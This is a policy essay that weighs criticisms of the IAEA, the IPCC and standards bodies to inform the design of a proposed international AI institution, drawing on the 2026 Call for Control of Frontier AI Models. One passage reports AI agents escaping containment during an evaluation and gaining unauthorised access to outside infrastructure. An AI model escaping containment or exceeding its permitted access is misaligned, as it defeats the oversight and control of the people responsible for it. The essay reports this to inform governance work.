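# Criticisms of the IAEA, the IPCC and standards bodies, and what they imply for a new AI institution

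## The IAEA, the IPCC, standards bodies and the AI institution now proposed

Proposals for an international institution to govern artificial intelligence (AI) usually take an existing body as their model, most often the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes; the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments; or one of the organisations that write technical standards, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). All of them have had critics for decades. Critics say that the IAEA has conflicting duties and weak enforcement, that governments dilute the IPCC's findings, and that standards bodies work slowly and behind closed doors. In September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked the members of the United Nations (UN) to explore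 creating an institution for AI. Whoever designs it will have to know which of these criticisms would apply to it.

### The IAEA

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, less than four years after US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed such an agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. It is based in Vienna and has about 180 member states. Its staff help members use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and farming, and check that material from civilian programmes is not used in weapons. Critics call these two roles the dual mandate.

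The checks are called safeguards. A state declares what nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors compare the declaration with the records at each plant, measure the material, fix seals and cameras to equipment, and take samples. They do this under an agreement between the state and the agency that binds the state under international law. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires every party other than the recognised nuclear-weapon states to conclude such an agreement. Many states have also accepted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The agency also publishes nuclear safety standards, but for most purposes these are advisory.

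All IAEA members meet once a year in the General Conference, which approves the budget. Most of the power lies with the Board of Governors, 35 states that meet several times a year. The outgoing Board picks 13 of them, chiefly for their advanced nuclear industries, and the General Conference elects the other 22. The Board settles most questions by simple majority, and no state has a veto. When inspectors report a breach, the Board can make a non-compliance finding, a decision that the state has broken its safeguards obligations, and report the state to the UN Security Council. The agency itself can withdraw technical help and suspend the state's membership privileges. Sanctions are a matter for the Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto.

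### The IPCC

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. Its members are 195 governments. Governments and observer organisations nominate the scientists who write its reports, who are volunteers. Several hundred of them work on each major assessment, which takes the panel five to eight years. For each assessment, they review published research rather than doing new research, judge how strongly it supports each conclusion, and revise their drafts after comments from outside experts and governments.

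Governments agree on the outline of an IPCC report before the authors start, and they elect the Bureau, the group of scientists that selects the authors and oversees the work. Once the authors have finished, government delegates give line-by-line approval to the Summary for Policymakers, the short version that most officials will read. They decide by consensus, which means that a text passes when no participant sustains an objection, so a delegation can let through a sentence it dislikes.

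IPCC reports are not legally binding. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a literature review of proposals for new AI bodies, quotes the panel's description of its role as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". But governments approve the reports' findings beforehand, so their negotiators cannot easily dispute those findings at climate conferences.

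### Standards bodies

A technical standard is a written specification, such as the dimensions of a shipping container, the way to test a plug, or the steps a company should take to manage a product's risks. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write international standards, and CEN and CENELEC write European ones. Their members are national organisations, one per country, such as BSI in Britain or DIN in Germany. Many of these organisations are private associations. The members send experts to technical committees, and many of the experts work for companies that the standards will affect.

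A committee drafts a text, collects comments and tries to reach consensus, which means, as at the IPCC, general agreement with no sustained opposition from an important interest. The national members then vote. At ISO, a draft passes if two-thirds of the members taking part in the committee's work approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. One determined country can therefore delay a standard but cannot block it indefinitely.

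Standards are voluntary in themselves, but they gain force when others adopt them, for example when a buyer writes one into a contract or a legislator refers to one. European Union (EU) law has the most developed version of this. The European Commission requests a harmonised standard to support an EU law and publishes the reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that the product of a company that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). A company that doesn't follow the standard has to show compliance by its own means. The EU is using this method for its AI Act. ISO and IEC run a joint committee on AI.

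The IAEA comes closest to having power of its own, but even its Board depends on the Security Council for any severe penalty. The authority of an IPCC report or an ISO standard comes from the governments, courts and buyers that rely on it. Some of the proposals below assume an AI institution that could directly restrain a government or a large company, which none of the bodies usually taken as models can do alone.

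### From an "IAEA for AI" to the Call of September 2026

The IPCC served as a model for an AI institution before the IAEA did. According to Maas and Villalobos, France and Canada planned an Intergovernmental Panel on AI in 2018, which eventually became the Global Partnership on AI, a looser forum. The nuclear comparison became prominent in 2023. That May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities, would probably need something like the IAEA. They described an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. In June, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he was open to the idea of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA.

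By then there was a crowd of proposals, and Maas and Villalobos sorted 49 of them by the job that the new body would do. They found seven institutional models:

- building scientific consensus
- building political consensus and setting norms
- coordinating policy and regulation
- enforcing standards or restrictions
- stabilisation and emergency response
- joint international research
- distributing benefits or access

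The IPCC is Maas and Villalobos's leading example of the first model. The IAEA fits more than one model. Its inspections resemble enforcement and its technical assistance resembles the distribution of benefits, and they cite it as a case of a combined institution. Standards bodies probably belong under coordination, though an enforcer can also use a standard to judge compliance. The classification is useful because it separates the meanings of "IAEA for AI", which can be an inspectorate, an aid programme, or both. It cannot show which of the models would work, and Maas and Villalobos acknowledge that the odds are against any new body. They note that states now prefer to extend existing norms and adapt existing organisations, and that US policy has been moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements.

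Three years later a group of governments took up the idea. On 21 September 2026 Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched a joint statement on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the official text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, refers to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Biometric Update, *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*).

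The Call makes three requests, each to a different group. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols that require testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. UN member states should start from existing international mechanisms and look into founding an institution that could write standards, make verification possible, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a model triggers extra duties or, as here, an international response.

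Such an institution would do the work of a standards body and a good part of the work of the IAEA. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI already does the IPCC's kind of work. It released its first thematic brief on the day of the launch, and Guterres welcomed both the brief and the Call in a post on X, reproduced in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*. None of the older bodies has a close counterpart to the duty to convene states when a threshold is reached. The IAEA's Board takes up suspected breaches of agreements, but an AI body of this kind would also have to meet when a model became more capable, even if nobody had broken a rule.

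The existing mechanisms are mostly recent. A UN timeline runs from a warning by Guterres to the General Assembly in 2017, through his High-Level Advisory Body on AI in 2023, to the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact in 2024. The UN takes its mandate on AI from the Pact and the Compact, but nothing on the timeline provides for inspectors.

Both sponsors have the nuclear agency in mind. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to the Turkish news site Anews. Stubb told Politico that an IAEA-like body within the UN was "our personal preference", as the Romanian site DCNews reported in *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale*. He added that the options should stay open so that nobody would reject the body merely for being part of the UN. In the same report, Støre hoped that the G7 and the G20, under its coming British presidency,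 would take up the subject because they are more focused than the UN. Maas and Villalobos had listed this choice between a formal organisation and an informal club among the questions that any designer would have to settle.

Hindustan Times pointed out that the statement is not binding and creates no agency, thresholds or testing regime. Governments would have to negotiate all of that.

### Who has signed, and who has not

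The official Finnish list has 22 names, which explains why some newspapers wrote of 22 countries. Finland appears twice, for its president and its prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. That leaves 20 countries: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain, Moldova, Türkiye, Kazakhstan, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Canada and Australia. A companion release by the President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gives the same count. A day after the launch, Stanciuc (2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The statement remains open to others.

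The United States and China are not on the list, and neither are Britain, France, Japan and India, as The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) also reported. Some accounts give a confused picture of France's position, perhaps because it supports a similar document of its own. On 9 November France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, but not Google or Meta. The US Treasury secretary attended the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but the United States did not sign. The Paris text is more cautious about a new institution than the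 September one. Its signatories will study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

China has its own project, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, whose purpose it describes as international cooperation and global governance in AI. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reported that 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, signed an agreement to establish it on 16 July 2026. Two groups of states are therefore working on institutions, and the country with the most prominent AI companies has signed neither the September Call nor the Paris one.

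Scientists have asked for something narrower. *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (Report.az, 2026), which relays Reuters, describes an open letter of 13 October from about 400 researchers in 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They argue that voluntary commitments by industry are not enough, and they want a body that would set standards for containing AI systems with advanced cyber abilities and keep a registry of serious incidents. Support for more law is uneven even among signatories of the Call. A few days before the letter, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, although the Commission's president had endorsed an international institution three weeks earlier.

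The UN's next step is an informal General Assembly meeting on responsible AI on 15 December 2026, ahead of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. Biometric Update describes an emerging division of labour in which the UN coordinates, standards bodies write the technical requirements, national governments make and enforce the rules, and independent evaluators verify compliance. Under that arrangement, a new institution might have little to do beyond coordination. The Call's sponsors want it to do more, and as they add functions they have to answer more of the criticisms made of the older bodies.

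### When a criticism carries over

One objection to all such comparisons is that AI is too different for them to help. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and lists objections to the nuclear analogy. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect. Private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology develops quickly and unpredictably.

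Hatz accepts these differences but denies that they settle the matter. Copying a policy from one field to another requires close similarity, but most of the writers she read used the nuclear comparison for other purposes. Some borrowed concepts, such as deterrence, to describe a strategic problem precisely. Others drew warnings from it. A third use was to widen the range of ideas that policymakers will consider. After 1945 governments seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international organisation, so proposing something on that scale for AI is not unprecedented. It is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI because the two differ.

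Her argument is sound as far as it goes, but she kept only works that use a nuclear case to make recommendations for AI, so authors who tried the comparison and gave it up would seldom appear in her sample. The review is therefore better evidence of how people use the analogy than of whether their lessons are correct. A precedent can reveal a danger or a possibility, but the IAEA's record doesn't establish that an AI agency would succeed or fail in the same ways. The same holds for the IPCC. Roberts, whom Maas and Villalobos cite, doubts that AI is ready for such a panel, since governments had almost two decades of joint scientific assessments behind them when they created the IPCC. That remark is useful because it identifies a cause that one can look for in AI.

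A criticism of an older body should therefore pass a test before it counts for or against an AI institution:

1. Is it true of the body?
2. Does the fault come from the body's design or from its circumstances?
3. Does that cause exist in AI?

Design here means whatever a founding text can set, such as the voting rule, the mandate or the inspectors' rights. Circumstances are the conditions the founders face, such as rivalry between great powers, the state of the science and the number of companies involved. Drafters can avoid a fault of design by writing a different text. A fault of circumstance will recur under any text if AI shares the circumstance, but otherwise should not.

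The two are not always easy to separate, because governments choose a design under pressure. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it because, according to Boudreaux and colleagues (cited by Hatz), it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. A rule that looks like poor drafting today may be a concession that reluctant states demanded before they would join. If so, one has to ask whether similar states would demand the same concession again.

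Critics are right that nuclear inspection is unequal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a device before 1967, and they open to inspectors only the civilian facilities they choose to offer. Every other party must place all its nuclear material under safeguards. This division arose because five states already had the bomb when the treaty was negotiated and would not give it up. It does not come from the IAEA's Statute, which is eleven years older than the treaty and makes no such distinction. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

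Similarly, the companies that build frontier AI models are based in a few countries, and the two leading countries, the United States and China, have not signed the Call. The nuclear regime has survived for half a century despite excusing the states that already had weapons, and its treaty could still do its main job, which was to keep others from getting them. But the institution in the Call is meant to verify the most advanced models, and it would have few left to verify if the United States and China were exempt.

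## Whether one agency should both promote and police AI

The IAEA's founders wrote its dual mandate into its Statute, but the founders of an AI agency could leave a dual mandate out of theirs. Article II requires the IAEA to try to "accelerate and enlarge" atomic energy's contribution to peace, health and prosperity worldwide. The agency must also ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its help for a military purpose.

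The duty to control is narrower than the duty to promote, because it covers only help that the agency provides, requests or supervises. Inspection began as a condition of aid, so a state that asks for help with a nuclear project must agree to keep the project peaceful and accept safeguards. If the state breaks the agreement, the agency can stop the help and take back its material. The Statute lets the agency inspect other nuclear activities only when the states concerned ask it to.

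### From Atoms for Peace to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, Eisenhower proposed that governments with nuclear programmes give uranium and fissile material to an international agency, which would store it and supply it to others for electricity, farming and medicine. Countries without nuclear technology would gain access to it, and the suppliers would gain some assurance about how it was used. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA at the University of Vienna, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* that Eisenhower also wanted to legitimise nuclear technology despite its risks, turn public attention away from its military side and shape the new world order. The United States therefore wanted to promote nuclear technology partly for its own benefit.

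The Non-Proliferation Treaty made this into a much larger bargain. Article III requires safeguards whether or not the agency has ever helped the state concerned. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the governments that joined the treaty to exchange equipment, materials and information. They can do so through the IAEA or through direct deals with one another, so the bargain doesn't strictly need a single agency to both promote and police nuclear energy.

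Critics of the dual mandate argue that promotion biases an agency's judgement about safety, that technical aid helps states build weapons, and that promotion takes money from inspection. They often fail to distinguish these three complaints.

### Bias in safety judgements

The usual example of biased judgement is the US Atomic Energy Commission. From 1954 it had to encourage private companies to build nuclear power plants while also licensing and regulating those plants. By the early 1970s its critics, including engineers at government laboratories, were accusing it of neglecting safety problems for the sake of the industry. In 1974 Congress voted to abolish it. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and another new agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and development.

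The presidential commission that investigated the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator, which had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff. The split had removed the regulator's legal duty to promote nuclear power, but it could not change the staff's habits or the industry's interest in lenient rules.

The IAEA has much less room for this kind of bias, because it doesn't license reactors. In *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?* (2017), Mark Hibbs, a nuclear policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, traces the agency's efforts to gain more authority over safety. It sought to make its safety standards legally binding as early as the 1960s, but the Board of Governors never agreed. In the 1970s the agency gave up its aim of inspecting plants against those standards. After the Fukushima accident in 2011,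 its staff proposed that states formally commit to hosting safety reviews, but powerful states defeated the proposal. The staff kept asking for powers that one would expect them to avoid if promotion had made the agency soft on safety. Governments refused because they wanted to keep control of safety at home.

The IAEA openly favours nuclear technology. In his foreword to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), the Director General praises the technology's "clean and precise solutions" and notes that more countries plan to use nuclear power against climate change. Hibbs doubts that such enthusiasm makes the agency reckless. Before a 2006 IAEA seminar for newcomers to nuclear power, the head of an East African delegation told him that his country would have a plant in ten years. Afterwards the delegate thought it would take thirty. The story suggests that the agency's staff were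 candid with a beginner, but it can't show how candid they would be about an established industry.

The AEC is a closer comparison for AI than the IAEA is. A safeguards inspector checks whether a state has diverted nuclear material, and an agency can promote nuclear power stations without wanting any state to do that. But an AI agency that had to judge whether a frontier model was safe enough to train or release would be judging the product it was supposed to promote, as the AEC did with reactors. The complaint about bias is therefore stronger against such an agency than against the IAEA.

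### Aid that could help a weapons programme

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme gives members equipment, training and fellowships. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in *Nuclear Nonproliferation and Safety* (1997) that the recipients included Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The IAEA had set aside about $1.3 million for 1995 to 1999 for work connected with Iran's Bushehr power plant. The United States opposed the plant because the technology and training could advance an Iranian weapons programme. But US officials told GAO that the vast majority of projects raised no such concern, because they were generally in fields such as medicine and agriculture.

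GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009) calculated, according to the Arms Control Association, that Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which the US State Department then listed as sponsors of terrorism, had received a total of $55 million from the programme between 1997 and 2007. The United States was paying a quarter of the programme's fund. In testimony two years later, GAO added that neither the State Department nor the IAEA tried systematically to limit aid to these countries. It said the same of aid to India, Israel and Pakistan, which have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and to states that had not completed their safeguards agreements or an Additional Protocol. A former head of the programme told GAO that the IAEA judged requests strictly on their technical merits.

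The Statute partly explains this. It forbids the agency to attach political, economic or military conditions to aid if they conflict with the Statute. The rule protects poorer members from donors who would use aid to pressure them, but it also makes it hard to refuse a government merely because others distrust it. Since 1979 the Board has required recipients to sign an agreement that their projects are peaceful, and Hibbs reports that a few states gave up future aid on principle rather than sign. The Board can also turn down a project. After the agency found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, members argued over aid for the country's Arak reactor, and the Board did not approve the aid.

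GAO's figures show where the money went, but not whether it contributed to a weapon. *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* (Law and Ho, 2023) cites two relevant statistical studies. Fuhrmann (2009) found that countries which received civilian nuclear help under bilateral agreements were more likely to start weapons programmes. Brown and Kaplow (2014) found a similar link for IAEA aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle (the production and treatment of reactor fuel). Part of the link may run the other way, since a government already considering a bomb has good reason to ask for such help. Either way, aid with the fuel cycle needs closer checks than aid with cancer treatment.

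Aid is harder to sort in this way when the technology is general-purpose. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023) warns that AI's dual-use nature might prevent an international body from distributing useful systems widely. A model that helps a biologist design a vaccine may also help someone design a pathogen. The contrast with nuclear technology is smaller than it seems, though. Röhrlich points out that most proliferation crises were disputes about where peaceful use ended, and governments had to negotiate that line.

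The size of the largest training runs gives an AI agency some protection against misuse of its aid. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calculates that the largest run of 2030 could use 5 gigawatts of power, after hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. No plausible aid programme would give a country the means for such a run. But a much smaller computing centre could still run a dangerous model that somebody else had trained, so an agency would have to check how recipients used the equipment as well as how much they received.

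### Competition for money

The complaint about money can be tested against the IAEA's accounts. Its operational regular budget, which members pay mainly through compulsory contributions, is €436.1 million for 2026. The IAEA divides it as follows:

| Programme | € million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear verification, mainly safeguards | 171.4 | 39% |
| Policy, management and administration | 94.6 | 22% |
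| Nuclear techniques for development and the environment | 48.5 | 11% |
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and nuclear science | 47.7 | 11% |
| Nuclear safety and security | 42.8 | 10% |
| Management of technical cooperation | 31.1 | 7% |

Verification receives by far the largest share of this budget. But the budget excludes the technical cooperation projects themselves, for which the agency expects another €129.1 million, largely from voluntary contributions. With that money, work on nuclear power, development and technical cooperation comes to about €256 million, although part of it pays for safety projects. Whether promotion or inspection receives more therefore depends on which funds one counts.

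Hibbs describes how, soon after the Non-Proliferation Treaty expanded the IAEA's inspection work, countries with and without nuclear technology agreed to tie growth in safeguards funding to growth in the aid fund. Some participants viewed the agreement as a cynical compromise. Between 1970 and 1994, the annual safeguards budget rose from $1.2 million to about $100 million, and the aid fund rose from about $5 million to about $50 million. Inspection grew much faster than aid, so it is hard to argue that aid deprived inspection of money. Funding promotion seems instead to have been a condition for expanding the inspectorate.

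Members still bargain over how much aid should accompany safeguards. GAO reported in 1997 that the United States and other major donors regarded safeguards as the agency's most important function, whereas most developing countries thought technical assistance just as important. In May 2026 the Group of 77 (2026), a coalition of developing countries that spoke jointly with China, asked for a balance between promotional and other activities. It also wanted the target for the aid fund, €98 million for 2027, to change in step with the regular budget. The EU argued in the same meetings that safeguards are a legal obligation and will probably need more money as the amount of nuclear material under inspection grows (*EU Statement on Agenda item 5*, 2026). The Statute requires a two-thirds majority for budget decisions, which gives aid recipients considerable bargaining power over the inspectors'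 funding.

Funding for IAEA inspections has some protection. Under the Statute, members share the cost of safeguards on a fixed scale, while charges and voluntary contributions pay for much of the material help. The IAEA also calculates each member's contribution for safeguards separately from that for other work. Hibbs adds that safeguards became easier to fund once states had a treaty obligation to accept them. An AI agency founded on voluntary commitments would have no such obligation to rely on, and its inspectors would have to compete for money with programmes that most members found more useful.

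### What promotion bought

The case for the IAEA's dual mandate is that an agency that only inspected would have had little to offer a country with no reactors, and would have looked like a way for the nuclear powers to keep others from catching up. According to Hibbs, technical cooperation is the main reason the great majority of members belong to the agency. Aid also gives a government something to lose if it breaks the rules, and it brings the agency's staff into regular contact with the institutes and officials that inspectors later deal with.

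Promotion may also have sustained the IAEA until it had more to inspect. Backovsky and Bryson (2023), in *Going Nuclear?*, defend the agency as a model for AI. They attribute much of its success to the years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, when it could build up expertise and legitimacy, so that it was ready to take on the inspections. It had few safeguards to apply in those early years, and without other work it might not have lasted. Backovsky and Bryson also think it an advantage that the agency combines technical and political functions, and they consider American resistance to combining them in AI a mistake.

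This defence explains the IAEA's wide membership better than it explains why states accepted inspection. A state can join the agency and receive aid without placing all its nuclear activities under safeguards, as India, Israel and Pakistan have done. Full inspection comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which states also had security reasons to join, because it restrained their neighbours. Aid does not reward states for accepting more inspection either. Hibbs notes that the share of member states receiving money from the fund rose from 20% in 1980 to nearly 100% in 1990, and aid that nearly every member receives is a weak incentive to accept more inspection. Still, governments negotiated the treaty with Article IV in it, and nobody knows how many would have signed without it. Röhrlich interprets the whole history as one in which states adopted the instruments they could agree on, which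 were not the most foolproof ones.

### Whether the bargain would work for AI

In the 1950s, a government that wanted a reactor usually had to get it from another government. By contrast, companies sell AI across borders, anyone with an internet connection can use it, and some developers let people download their models for free. An international agency would add little by promoting AI use in general, and few governments would accept inspectors in return for something their citizens already have.

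Other things remain scarce, including computing power, data and trained people. An article from the National University of Singapore, *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, warns that AI will widen the existing gaps in these unless governments act, and calls for an international agency that would share the gains as well as reduce the risks. Belfield cites two French proposals of the same kind, a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. Help with testing might be worth more than either. A health ministry can buy a model from a foreign company, but it may have no way to check whether the model is safe, and the company has no strong reason to provide an independent check.

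Developing countries' demands at the IAEA suggest what they would want from an AI agency. The Group of 77 has asked for aid funding that is "sufficient, assured and predictable", more senior posts for people from under-represented countries, and consultation on how the IAEA itself uses AI. Poorer countries would probably ask an AI agency for guaranteed money instead of annual pledges, for a share of its jobs and for a say in its priorities. They could also turn to China's World AI Cooperation Organisation, which presents itself as a body for cooperation, and an agency that offered only inspections would compare badly with it.

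Even a generous offer of technical aid would not sway the countries that matter most. The IAEA offered help to the same states that it wanted to inspect. In AI these are mostly different states, because the companies that train frontier models are concentrated in the United States and China, and neither needs the aid. Only security or commercial interests could persuade them to accept inspection. Benefit-sharing would serve the more limited purpose of recruiting countries that have no frontier developers but could later host a data centre. Otherwise, a company that disliked the rules might move its training to one of them. Their support would also make it harder to dismiss the agency as a club of rich countries.

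### One agency, a divided agency or separate bodies

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency with the full dual mandate, adapted almost word for word from Article II of the IAEA Statute. It would develop safeguard standards, monitor compliance and promote research, access and benefit-sharing. He answers three common criticisms of the IAEA comparison: that states disagree about the risks, that software is intangible and that the IAEA has failed. In that discussion he does not address the conflict between promoting and policing AI. His design would make the conflict sharper, because the agency would go beyond aiding poorer countries and promote frontier AI development itself while making sure that it was safe. The proposal from Singapore avoids part of this difficulty because its agency would not license every model.

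An agency with separate departments and budgets would keep the bargain and reduce the conflict. The IAEA already does this in part. It has a separate verification programme and calculates safeguards contributions separately, and when inspectors report non-compliance, the Director General must pass the report to the Board. But the same Director General runs both promotion and inspection, and the same Board oversees them. The founders of an AI agency could go further by having the governing board appoint the chief inspector directly, setting the inspection budget by formula, and limiting the promotional side to skills, testing and useful applications so that it had no stake in the success of frontier models.

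In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho and colleagues divide the functions between an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which sets standards, and a Frontier AI Collaborative, which distributes access to the technology. This arrangement comes closest to the American solution of 1974. Its weakness is that the regulator has no benefits to offer, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to reward states for taking part. Bayer (2025) accepts this weakness and proposes an EU-led organisation with a mandate limited to frontier risks, hoping that a shared danger will unite states more easily than a long list of aims. Separate bodies may also fail to coordinate. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) considers managing fragmentation essential to cooperation on AI, and Backovsky and Bryson want a central agency because the existing forums already compete with one another.

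The choice should depend on what the inspectors do. If they only check whether companies have carried out the tests and precautions they declared, a promotional department gives them little reason to report falsely, and a divided agency would probably be good enough. If they decide whether a model is safe to train or release, the AEC's record is a strong reason to put promotion in another organisation. The founders could still keep the bargain by writing it into the treaty, as governments did with Articles III and IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that accepted the rules would be entitled to support from the body that shares benefits. The treaty would have to state when an inspection finding suspends that support, or the two bodies would have to negotiate this in the middle of a dispute.

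## What inspectors may see and what they can detect

A treaty that suspends support after an inspection finding relies on inspectors to notice violations. Whether the IAEA's inspectors would notice one depends on what a state lets them see and how precisely they can measure it. Critics point out that for decades the agency checked little beyond what governments declared, and that even at a declared plant its measurements can miss enough plutonium for many bombs.

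### From a declaration to a conclusion

A state under full safeguards declares its nuclear material and facilities to the IAEA and provides the design of each plant, so that inspectors can work out where to measure. The operator keeps accounts of what enters and leaves the plant and takes stock, usually once a year. This produces a Physical Inventory Listing, which *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes as an itemised record of the type, quantity, form and location of all nuclear material at the plant.

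Inspectors compare this record with the operator's accounts and with reports from other states that have supplied or received material. At the plant they count and weigh a sample of the items, measure their radiation and send small amounts of material to a laboratory.

Environmental sampling can reveal undeclared nuclear work. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories search the dust for particles of uranium and plutonium. Enrichment, which raises the share of the uranium isotope that reactors and weapons use, releases uranium particles. If a state has declared only low enrichment at a plant but the particles are highly enriched, the state has to explain them. Either the declaration is wrong or the particles came from somewhere else.

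Analysts then evaluate the state as a whole, roughly once a year. According to Krawec, they compare the state's reports, the inspectors' findings, and other information such as satellite images or scientific papers. They also use a database that searches public sources twice a day for keywords connected with nuclear technology. Each analyst confirms or discards the entries for a set of countries. If engineers in a country with no declared enrichment work published a paper on centrifuge design, the analyst would have a reason to ask questions.

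The scope of the agency's yearly conclusion about a state depends on how much it could check. For a state with an Additional Protocol, it can conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For a state with only the basic agreement, its conclusion covers only the *declared* material.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Governments negotiated the IAEA's basic safeguards agreement in 1970 and 1971. It gave the agency the right to make sure that all of a state's nuclear material was under safeguards, but routine inspections covered only declared facilities and, within them, mostly a set of agreed measuring points. West Germany, Japan and other industrial states without nuclear weapons had pressed for these limits because they feared that inspectors would disrupt their plants and learn commercial secrets.

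Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, where they checked the reactor fuel and found it in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up any nuclear weapons work and gave the IAEA far wider rights to search the country. Inspectors then found a large undeclared uranium enrichment programme, part of it at Tuwaitha in buildings close to the ones they had been visiting.

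The accounting had worked, in that Iraq's declared material was still there, but accounting can't reveal a plant that a state hasn't declared. The critics were therefore right about early safeguards. The fault was in the design, because the access rules limited inspectors to declared places. That limit was also a concession to governments that would have resisted a more intrusive agreement.

The IAEA made some changes under its existing authority, such as taking environmental samples routinely and requiring earlier information about new plants. Other changes needed new legal rights, so the Board approved a model text for the Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it must also report on uranium mines, on research into the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, on factories that make enrichment equipment, and on every building at a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit such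 places at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already inspecting the site. They can take environmental samples there and ask to take them elsewhere. The state may cover sensitive equipment or restrict a route through a building, as long as the inspectors can still answer the question that prompted the visit.

More than 140 states now have an Additional Protocol in force, but it remains voluntary. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a comparison of six ways of governing AI and other technologies, Rost (2026) objects that the states of most concern can decline the most intrusive inspections. The IAEA discovered what the basic agreement lacked after governments had already joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had to ask each of them to accept further obligations.

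An AI agency would face the same pressure for narrow access rules, and the pressure would probably be stronger because inspectors might see a frontier developer's most valuable assets, its models and training methods. If the founders limited inspections to declared data centres, they would repeat the mistake of 1971. They would do better to start with a right to look for undeclared data centres and rules that protect commercial secrets, because a right added later would probably be optional.

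The five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) are exempt from most of this. They offer civilian facilities for inspection, but the IAEA selects only a few of these, and the government can take a facility off the list. The agency spends little effort on them because a state that may lawfully make nuclear weapons has no need to divert material from a civilian plant. Its conclusion for these states covers only the material under safeguards at the selected facilities.

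A similar exemption would weaken inspections more in AI than in the nuclear field, even if it covered only military and intelligence data centres. A weapons plant looks different from a power station, but military and civilian AI can run on the same chips and start from the same model. Inspectors could vouch for the civilian sites they had visited, but they would have no basis for a conclusion about the country as a whole.

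### How much plutonium could go missing

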